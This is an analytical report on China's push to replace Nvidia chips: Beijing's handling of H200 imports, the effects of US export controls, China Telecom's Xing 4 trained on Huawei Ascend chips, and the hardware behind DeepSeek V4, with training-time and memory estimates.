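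A credible domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips might also improve China's bargaining position. After DeepSeek released its software for Huawei's chips in December 2026, an analyst in the state-run Global Times said Nvidia must ease its sales restrictions or cut its prices (Chu, 2026, in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). But the restrictions come mainly from the US and Chinese governments, and Nvidia can't lift them.

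Beijing hopes that exporting AI technology will bring it influence abroad, but so far it has gained little. Huawei leads a campaign, backed by Beijing, to export Chinese AI technology and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, The Straits Times reports. The Five-Year Plan includes computing infrastructure in other countries and support for AI in developing ones. But Huawei can't meet demand at home, so exporting chips leaves fewer for Chinese developers. Foreign governments may also hesitate. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement soon afterwards.

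### How Beijing handled the H200

The H200 forced the government to choose between these aims, because it is much better than the H20 and developers badly wanted it for training. President Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, but in May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said the company had yet to earn any revenue from it there.

In July The Information reported that Beijing would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). That was less than half of what the companies had asked for (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Companies could use the H200s only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference (권, 2026, *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*).

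This condition suits Chinese chips, which handle inference well enough but are harder to use for pre-training. It also limits the damage that a US cut-off could do. If Nvidia's chips became unavailable, a company might have to delay its next model, but it could keep serving its current one. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who also see the decision as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

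In mid-July Kessler, the US export-control chief, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although the US had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story about a Financial Times report, says Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow.

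Regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, but the city lacks the data centres and possibly the power supply for so many chips, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. Purchases also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. A chip in Hong Kong would be just as exposed to a remote shut-off as one in Shanghai, so the preference for keeping H200s outside the mainland is better explained by a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers than by fear of hidden controls.

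In early November Reuters reported that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would match about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in total peak 16-bit speed, close to the highest estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026. Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its own industry. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by late November, even though it held some US licences.

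### What the companies prefer

Chinese developers have often been less committed to domestic chips than their government has. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, the company trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) treats the decision to allow some H200 imports as a sign of how much Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia's software.

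Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips without importing them legally. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that about 24 percent of Chinese AI companies' computing power came from Nvidia chips rented abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled ones (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*). The Straits Times, however, describes the smuggling of Nvidia's most sophisticated chips as modest. The two accounts may cover different chips, since the think tank's estimate is not limited to the newest models. Nobody can count smuggled goods precisely, but even if the true share is half the estimate, it suggests that many companies will accept legal risk and high prices to get Nvidia hardware.

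When these companies do buy Chinese chips, they also consider suppliers other than Huawei, including their own chip units. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Alibaba plans to spend more on its in-house chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on chips of its own. Tencent may direct more money to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though it expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier. Huawei competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud services, so both have good reason not to depend on it. The government counts any of these chips as progress towards self-reliance, even if the extra designs do little to relieve the shortage.

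### Did US controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that the US created Huawei's market by removing Nvidia from it. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. He had a commercial interest in ending the controls, but purchases by Chinese companies support part of his argument.

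Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 chip in August 2019, but the big Chinese internet companies kept buying mainly from Nvidia for the next three years. Reuters reported that Baidu ordered 1,600 of Huawei's 910B chips in August 2023, for about 450 million yuan, to prepare for a time when it might not be able to buy from Nvidia. After the US restricted access to rented chips abroad in November 2026, Tencent considered moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, so the shift could be worth 15 billion, more than 30 times Baidu's order.

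Sales figures are harder to interpret. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. The US began requiring licences for the H20 that spring, but demand for AI was also booming after DeepSeek's success in January, so Cambricon would probably have grown quickly without the new rule.

Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided on self-reliance long before October 2022, so the US lost little by restricting sales and gained time. The dates support the first claim, since China set up the chip fund in 2014 and adopted Made in China 2025 a year later. The fund raised almost exactly half of its money in two rounds before the 2022 controls. But the second round followed the US action against ZTE and came five months after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, so only the first round clearly predates US pressure.

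The policy also changed after 2022. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021 already made semiconductors a major priority, but as part of ordinary industrial modernisation. He finds that the 15th plan focuses much more on security and control over critical technologies. Schaefer attributes the 15th plan's emphasis on using chips efficiently to the US controls.

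The failure of the 70 percent target helps reconcile these arguments. China had the policy and the money before 2022, but its leading AI companies had little reason to accept worse chips until the US imposed its controls. So it seems that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers find customers but didn't cause Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance.

Whether this helped China overall depends on the type of control. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Huawei's chips, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory reduce the number Huawei can make. By late 2026, supply was a tighter limit than demand. SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues. Reuters' sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, which suggests that domestic chipmakers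 couldn't absorb all the money meant for Nvidia. Further limits on Nvidia's sales would at first mostly lengthen waits and raise prices, but higher prices give Huawei more to spend on research, so the benefit to China may come later.

Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, similarly distinguished the short-term loss of chips from the added incentive to develop Chinese ones.

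The H200 episode complicates the case for lifting the controls. After Washington approved the chip, Beijing blocked most of the sales itself, so US restrictions weren't the only thing keeping Nvidia out. Beijing had placed no comparable limits on Nvidia's AI chips before October 2022, when Chinese alternatives were weaker and American supplies seemed more dependable. The US controls may well have helped cause this change, but Washington can't now undo it simply by allowing more sales.

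## China Telecom's Xing 4, trained on 8,192 Huawei chips

To do without Nvidia, Chinese developers need to both pre-train and run large models on domestic chips. China Telecom's Xing 4 is one of the best-documented attempts at such pre-training. Its engineers chose the model's shape to suit Huawei's Ascend 910C, as Huawei had already tried with a larger model of its own.

### Huawei's precursor, Pangu Ultra MoE

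*Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu Team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. Testing many designs at that size would have taken too much compute, so the team settled some design questions using a 20-billion-parameter model. The smaller model learned better with 256 experts than with 64 or 128, for instance, while 512 added little.

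For the other choices, the team wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B. Given a proposed model and a plan for dividing it among chips, the simulator adds up the time for arithmetic, memory access and communication to predict how long one training step will take. The team used it to compare about 10,000 designs and chose one with 61 layers. In simulation, that design trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical model with 66 layers.

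The simulator was slightly optimistic, predicting 15.5 seconds for one step of the full-size model when the real step took 17.2. A test on a much smaller model was off by a similar proportion, so the ranking of designs is probably sound except where two were close. But the simulator predicts only speed, not whether a faster design will also learn well.

The team also improved the software that moves data between chips and manages their memory. Utilisation rose from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 percent on about 6,000. Total throughput rose 2.4-fold with about 50 percent more chips.

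### From TeleChat to Xing

China Telecom had trained several models on Huawei chips before Xing 4. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* reported that its TeleChat3 series ran only on the older Ascend 910B and on MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training models. These models still trailed leading US models on key benchmarks in January 2026, as KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* noted.

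China Telecom released the first Xing 4 model, with 29 billion parameters, in September 2026. In late November it published the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters (17 billion active) and can take in up to a million tokens at once. It formally launched that model on 4 December.

China Telecom wants the model to write code and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks in many steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so small delays in each call add up. The engineers therefore limited the model to fewer than 300 billion total parameters and fewer than 20 billion active ones, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

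### Fewer, wider layers

*TeleChat to Xing4* compares two layouts for the large model. One has 60 layers with narrow experts, and the other has 45 layers with experts a third wider. The number of layers times the width of an expert is 92,160 in both, so the experts hold about the same number of parameters in total. The 45-layer layout uses eight experts per token instead of six.

The wider layout gives the 910C's matrix units larger multiplications, and with 15 fewer layers the slower vector units interrupt them less often.

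In large-scale training runs, the engineers measured about 10 percent more throughput with 45 layers than with 60. They also report, from a mix of simulation and measurement, that the finished model would process prompts 20 percent faster and generate answers 11 percent faster. They chose 45 layers and say this preserves quality, but they did not publish test scores for the two layouts. A deeper model can apply more successive processing steps to each token, so any loss of quality might show up mainly on hard problems.

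### Sparse attention for long prompts

In a prompt of 256K tokens (262,144), attention has to deal with about 34 billion pairs of tokens in every layer. Xing 4's design reduces this work in three ways:

- Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the KV cache.
- DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which China Telecom took over from DeepSeek, adds a small component called an indexer. The indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step reads only those with the highest scores.
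- IndexShare reuses one layer's selection in later layers. According to 量子位, the model makes a new selection every fourth layer and reuses it in the three layers between.

The engineers used Huawei's simulator, Zhanlu, to estimate the gains over MLA alone for a group of 32 Ascend 910C cards and texts of 256K tokens.

| Design (simulated) | Prompt tokens per second | Answer tokens per second | Wait for the first token |
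|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MLA and DSA | 2.67 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| MLA, DSA and IndexShare | 4.68 | 1.27 | 0.21 |

Prompts gain much more than answers, since sparse attention doesn't spare the chip from rereading the active parameters as the model writes.

Sharing the selection helps so much because the indexer, though designed to need little compute, can take longer than the sparse attention itself. In training measurements of one layer's forward pass at 256K tokens, the indexer took 21.5 milliseconds to choose which tokens to read, and the attention took 13.5 milliseconds to read them.

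The figure for Xing4.1-Preview, the model that people can download, is 2.67, although 凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, reports 4.68. The higher figure depends on IndexShare, which China Telecom plans to switch on in a later release. For now, the model makes a separate selection in each of its DSA layers. Both figures come from simulations, and the engineers warn that real servers may do less well.

### Splitting the model among the chips

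At two bytes per parameter, the model's 285 billion parameters take up 570 gigabytes. A 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, and training also requires memory for other values, so the engineers had to split the model among many chips.

A common method is a pipeline. One group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the following ones, and so on. The engineers divide each batch of text into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. The later groups wait at the start until the first piece reaches them, and the earlier groups run out of work before the end. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is

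$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With four groups and eight pieces, that is 3/11, or about 27 percent.

China Telecom replaced the pipeline with hybrid sharding. Each chip in a supernode stores slices of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the chips exchange slices to assemble it, and afterwards they discard the slices they received. Each supernode holds its own copy of the model, so only the corrections to the parameters travel over the slower links between supernodes. The chips also exchange the next slices while still computing, which avoids much of the delay.

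On 1,024 NPUs, with 16 texts of 256K tokens in each step, hybrid sharding cut the measured step time from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. That is about 14.5 percent more throughput. The comparison is with a basic pipeline, however. A better-scheduled pipeline took 34.2 seconds, so the gain over that was about 7.5 percent. (量子位 reports 16.1 percent for the change to hybrid sharding, probably because someone divided the rounded times, 36 and 31 seconds.)

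Further changes saved more time. Muon, the method Xing 4 uses to update its parameters, needs the whole of each matrix, and many chips were repeating the same calculation on the same matrix. Giving each matrix to a single chip cut the step to 28.9 seconds. The engineers then tested two more changes separately, each against that 28.9-second step. Keeping some intermediate results in memory instead of recalculating them cut the time to 26.9 seconds, and finishing the indexer's training calculations layer by layer cut it to 24.5 seconds. They don't report a time for both changes together.

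Ordinary processors in each server prepare data and assign work to the accelerators, but background programs sometimes delay them. The engineers reserved some processor cores for training and moved other programs elsewhere. This raised throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10 percent on all 8,192. The gain was greater on the full cluster because, with more servers, it is more likely that at least one is delayed and the others have to wait for it.

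### How long the run might have taken

China Telecom hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used for pre-training, so an estimate needs an assumed number. Huawei's *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, another mixture-of-experts model trained on Ascend chips, has 15 billion active parameters and used 24 trillion tokens. If Xing 4 used as many, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

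operations. A 910C can do about 0.75 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 30 percent utilisation, the figure from Pangu Ultra MoE, 8,192 of them can do about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The run would take about 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days. Every 10 trillion tokens more or less would change that by about six days.

The run could take longer than the estimated 15 days. China Telecom doesn't publish Xing 4's utilisation, and at Pangu's earlier 18.9 percent the run would take 24 days. China Telecom also counts 8,192 "cards" where Huawei counts "NPUs", and if that number refers to single dies rather than complete two-die chips, the time would double. According to 凤凰网, the cluster was available only 81.8 percent of the time when it first started up, which would extend a 15-day run to 19 days. Engineers later raised availability to 99.1 percent by checking the equipment for hidden faults.

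The biggest uncertainty is the length of the training texts, because the simple formula leaves out most of the work that long texts add. The fastest measured step took 24.5 seconds to process about 4.2 million tokens on 1,024 NPUs. Even if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, a trillion tokens at that text length would occupy the full cluster for more than eight days, whereas the formula gives 15 hours for short texts at 30 percent utilisation. Developers usually save long texts for a late phase of training, but China Telecom doesn't say how many tokens it used there. Two weeks is therefore close to a minimum under these assumptions, and the run could have taken a month or more.

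The cluster's 8,192 chips equal about 1 to 3 percent of Huawei's plausible 2026 output, so the chip shortage doesn't rule out training runs of this size for a well-connected developer.

### How much of the training was domestic

China Telecom's launch text, published by DoNews as *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*, describes the chips, software framework and whole training process as domestic. 杨 (2026) repeats the claim in *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化* and attributes it to the company.

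*TeleChat to Xing4* makes a narrower claim than China Telecom's publicity. It says the engineers trained the 29-billion-parameter model "entirely on Ascend NPUs", but for the 285-billion-parameter model it says only that they pre-trained it on 910C cards. Its account of post-training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, names some of the software but no chips. One of the programs, SGLang, runs on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, so its use doesn't show which chips were involved. China Telecom may well have used Ascend chips for this stage too, but so far only its publicity supports that.

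There is also little independent evidence about the hardware. Huawei staff helped write the technical report. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) gives the same number of chips, but its source is Huawei's official account. China Telecom livestreamed its training dashboard in November, with 量子位 as one of the partners, but the dashboard showed a later model with a trillion parameters. Anyone can use the published weights to test what Xing4.1-Preview can do, but the weights don't reveal which chips it was trained on.

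The pre-training claim is still credible. The engineers give detailed measurements of problems specific to Ascend hardware, including some unflattering ones, and both companies had trained large models on these chips before.

Some of the figures from the broadcast are harder to use. 量子位 quotes the team as saying that the 910C at first reached 60 percent of the efficiency of equivalent Nvidia hardware, and that tuning raised "training efficiency" to 93 percent. The article doesn't define "training efficiency". It can't mean utilisation in the usual sense, since 93 percent would be about three times what Huawei achieved with Pangu. The team also put the cluster's availability at over 96 percent, while 凤凰网 reports 99.1 percent.

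The team gave more detail about the problems with the trillion-parameter model. At one point it had a lower training error than the 285-billion-parameter model but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small differences between the calculations in training and those in inference, which hadn't caused problems in the smaller model. They had to compare the two sets of calculations layer by layer and remove nearly all of the differences. So the success of the 8,192-chip run doesn't guarantee that the same methods will work on a much larger model.

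### How good the model is

The main outside test is SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark series. In its November 2026 rankings, Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 on agent tasks and tied for third with Hy3, behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, which shared first with 96.6. Xing4.1-Preview also came third on coding with 73.3, about ten points ahead of an older DeepSeek Flash model.

The coding result is the more useful of the two. When several models score above 96, a 0.4-point gap is weak evidence that one is better. The rivals named in the coverage are all Chinese, so these rankings don't show how the model compares with the best American ones. The technical report has no benchmark scores.

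凤凰网 also published a hands-on test with five tasks. The reviewer praised the model's planning when a fictional online shop ran out of stock, but found that details didn't always match across several long documents it wrote at once, and that its code had weaknesses in how it would run. Five tasks are too few to rank a model. China Telecom has tried the model in an internal system that covers more than 700,000 employees, and that trial should provide much better evidence if the company publishes the results.

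Xing4.1-Preview therefore looks like a competitive Chinese model for agents and coding, but not clearly one of the world's best.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to its model card, *LongCat-2.0*. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times the estimate for Xing 4. Meituan says it did both the full training and the large-scale serving on "AI ASIC superpods", which are clusters of specialised AI chips, and never had to return to an earlier saved version because training had gone wrong.

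Meituan's training hardware is less certain than headlines suggest. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes the figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators to Meituan. But xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* found that the company's official material gives neither the chip's name nor the number of cards, and traced the claim of "50,000 Ascend 910C" to Chinese media and guesswork. The figure is at least plausible. At 30 percent utilisation, 50,000 910Cs would finish training in about ten days and use some 12 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the "millions of accelerator-hours" given in the model card.

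LongCat-2.0 was one of five models in Shen's June 2026 list for the South China Morning Post, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-Image, BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World. The list mixes different stages of training. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, updating all of its parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* points out that this doesn't show the chips could pre-train such a model from scratch. Another project, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), used Ascend chips to further train the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

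Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. BitCPM-CANN comes from ModelBest, a start-up linked to the state through China Telecom, which led a funding round of hundreds of millions of yuan in the company in February (CnTechPost's *AI firm ModelBest raises multi-million yuan round led by China Telecom* (2026)).

Smaller projects are often more open about their hardware. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of 2.8 trillion tokens that took about 28 days on 128 Ascend 910Bs. The image model in *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) used 224 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, which together have about as much peak computing power as 60 Ascend 910Cs.

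More models trained on domestic chips are likely. Huawei said in September that developers had trained over 40 models on Ascend and CANN, 量子位 reports. According to a November headline in 第一财经, Alibaba's Qwen team was training its next model on chips from Alibaba's own T-Head unit.

In the table, "probably" marks an inference, which for BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World rests on the models' names and the newspaper's keywords.

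| Model | Domestic chips | Pre-training on them | Post-training on them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Reportedly 50,000, type undisclosed | Yes | Yes | *LongCat-2.0*, TechRadar |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | Type undisclosed | Yes | Not stated | Chi and Xu |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu) | Huawei Ascend | Yes | Probably | Zhipu |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Huawei-led version | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Not shown | Yes | Tom's Hardware |
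| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, operations-research version | Huawei Ascend | Not shown | Yes | *SLAI T-Rex* |
| BitCPM-CANN (ModelBest) | Probably Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Unclear | Shen |
| EvoPhys-World (probably Peking University) | Probably Moore Threads | Unclear | Unclear | Shen |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend | Yes | Probably | *openPangu-R-72B-2512* |
| Index SLM | 128 Ascend 910B | Yes | Not stated | *Index SLM Technical Report* |
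| JuZhou 1.0 | 224 Hygon K100 | Yes | Yes | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* |

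## DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia and Huawei hardware

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which makes its V4 models harder to classify than Xing 4. Some news reports say V4 was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, while a US official has said that DeepSeek trained its newest model on Nvidia chips that are banned from export to China.

DeepSeek released a preview of two V4 models on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. That is four times the estimate for Xing 4, while the estimate for Flash is about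 the same as for Xing 4.

### Compressing the cache

DeepSeek's previous main model, V3.2, used the sparse attention that China Telecom adopted for Xing 4. But at a context length of a million tokens, scoring earlier tokens with the indexer takes a lot of computation, and the KV cache still holds an entry for every token in every layer.

V4 therefore merges cache entries before it searches them. Nearly all of its layers alternate between two designs:

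- **Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA)** merges the entries of every 4 tokens into one. An indexer scores the merged entries, and V4-Pro reads the best 1,024.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA)** merges every 128 tokens into one entry. It needs no indexer, because so few entries remain that the model can read them all.

At a million tokens, a CSA layer stores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while an HCA layer stores and reads about 7,800. Each merged entry is a weighted average, so some detail can be lost. Every layer also keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed to limit this loss.

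DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10 percent of its KV cache. The reduction in arithmetic comes entirely from attention. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), so on short texts, where attention takes little computation, it does about a third more arithmetic per token. The 27 percent figure matters mainly for coding agents and other users with very long inputs.

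In DeepSeek's own tests, the compression doesn't seem to have hurt performance. Before post-training, V3.2 scored 40.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, while V4-Flash scored 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. But the V4 models also had newer and better training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of compression.

### What a smaller cache saves

A common attention design stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. Each of them consists of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

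$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes}$$

Over V4-Pro's 61 layers, that makes about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a million tokens. One user with a text that long would fill the memory of almost two Ascend 910Cs. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4's cache at about 2 percent of that 250 gigabytes, or 5 gigabytes for V4-Pro. V3.2's cache would then be about 50 gigabytes.

If a company served 1,000 such users at once, their caches would fill about 3,125 of the 16-gigabyte HBM stacks used in the 910C with V3.2, and about 313 with V4-Pro. The difference is enough memory to build 350 more 910Cs. Because China can barely make HBM, a better cache design substitutes for a good deal of factory output.

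V4-Pro's parameters offset a little of this because they take up more memory than V3.2's. They need at least 800 gigabytes, even though most use only four bits each, compared with 671 gigabytes for V3.2 at one byte each. The effect is small because all users share one copy of the parameters. American developers can use the same methods, since DeepSeek has published them.

With V4.1-Flash in September 2026, DeepSeek cut the long-range cache further, to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), HBM capacity limits how much cache a running model can hold. The new model is larger, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, but uses only 8 billion per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer.

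The 890 bytes per token come from 2.5 long-range cache entries of 356 bytes each. Only four of the model's 40 layers create their own long-range cache, and most of the others reuse it. Three of those four merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 per token. Each entry contains 512 four-bit numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, which take up 356 bytes with the scaling factors they need.

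V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which servers can keep in ordinary memory and fetch from as needed. At one byte per parameter, the tables would not fit in the HBM of a single Ascend 950DT.

Some design choices also make the model easier to move between chips. For the indexer, DeepSeek chose an open four-bit standard to support as many kinds of hardware as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its experiments. A company that planned to use only Nvidia chips would have had little reason to accept this small loss of accuracy.

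### What ran on which chip

The evidence differs a lot from one stage to the next.

| Work | Chips | Who says so | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to train a model, 2025 | Ascend (failed) | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times | None public |
| Pre-training of V4-Pro | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia | Unnamed US official, for Nvidia | GPU-specific training code |
| Part of V4-Flash's training | Ascend | Huawei | None public |
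| Test of expert parallelism | Nvidia and Ascend | DeepSeek | Public code for Nvidia only |
| Further training of V4-Pro, June 2026 | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Shenzhen government | Detailed technical paper |
| Serving of V4.1-Flash | Ascend 950DT | DeepSeek | Public code and operating data |
| Pre-training of V5 | Ascend (planned) | Unnamed industry sources | None yet |

DeepSeek returned to Nvidia because of "persistent technical problems" in the 2025 attempt. The Financial Times reported that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but that even with their help DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and weaker software. Neither company has published anything that confirms or refutes this account, but it is consistent with the problems that China Telecom's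 engineers later described.

The pre-training chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* covers the data, model settings and training schedule but doesn't name the chips. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on a Reuters report, says only that Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash. It adds that DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Fortune may have misattributed Huawei's statement to DeepSeek and applied it to both V4 models instead of part of the training of one.

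Huawei's claim is plausible, because China Telecom used Ascend chips to pre-train a model that needed about as much computing as Flash. But "part of the training" could mean weeks of pre-training or a brief experiment in post-training, and Huawei benefits if people assume it means weeks of pre-training.

The technical report also contains signs of Nvidia hardware. When a model trains, its attention layers add up many small corrections, and the order of the additions can change the result slightly. DeepSeek made the order predictable by giving each "SM", Nvidia's name for a processing block in its GPUs, its own buffer. This step happens only in training, so DeepSeek wrote at least some of V4's training software for Nvidia GPUs. This doesn't show which GPUs it used, or that it used them for everything.

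In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, which US rules keep out of China. The official didn't explain how the US government knew this. The official was probably referring to V4, but this isn't certain, because Reuters expected the model within days and V4 came out two months later. If it was V4, the claim more likely applies to Pro than to Flash, given Huawei's statement about Flash. Purchase records or training logs could show which chips DeepSeek used, but neither is public.

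DeepSeek's most specific statement about Ascend in the V4 report is that it validated its method of expert parallelism on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over many chips, and normally each chip waits for tokens to arrive from other chips before it starts computing. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups so that a chip can work on one group while the data for the next is on its way. This method was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most.

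The report also calculates how fast the links need to be. If *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and *d* is the width of an expert, each expert does 6*hd* operations on a token. The chips have to move 3*h* bytes to get the token there and back. The ratio for V4-Pro is

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 2 \times 3{,}072 = 6{,}144$$

operations per byte. An Ascend 950DT, with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would therefore need links of about 163 gigabytes per second to hide the transfers completely. Huawei has advertised about 2 terabytes per second for the 950 series, so this part of the work should suit its chips well.

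*DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou city government's website, EHangzhou, emphasized that DeepSeek had tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The word "symbolic" is accurate, because the test covered one component of the model and DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of that component's code with V4.

### Further training on the 910C

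In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said in a social media post that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team came from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city, and it started from weights that DeepSeek had already published. Feng doesn't list DeepSeek among the participants.

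*SLAI T-Rex*, the Loop Area Institute's July paper, probably describes the same project, since it covers the same model, type of chip and method, and it makes the claim much easier to assess. The researchers worked on V4-Flash and also trained V4-Pro on planning and scheduling problems, which raised its average score on four tests from 70.2 to 77.3 percent. Utilisation rose from 11.7 percent with publicly available settings to 34.2 percent after tuning, slightly above the 30 percent Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE.

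Before tuning, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. Only about a seventh of that came from sending tokens to experts, which supports DeepSeek's view that those transfers are manageable. Memory was also tight, with training using as much as 55 of the 64 gigabytes on each half of a 910C.

The slowest single operation in training was calculating corrections for V4's sparse attention. It took 17 percent of the computing time, but the vector units were doing arithmetic for less than a tenth of that. Sparse attention saves arithmetic by jumping to selected entries in memory, and on Ascend the processors spent most of their time waiting for those entries to arrive. A design that needs 27 percent of the arithmetic therefore won't necessarily finish in 27 percent of the time.

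### The plan for V5

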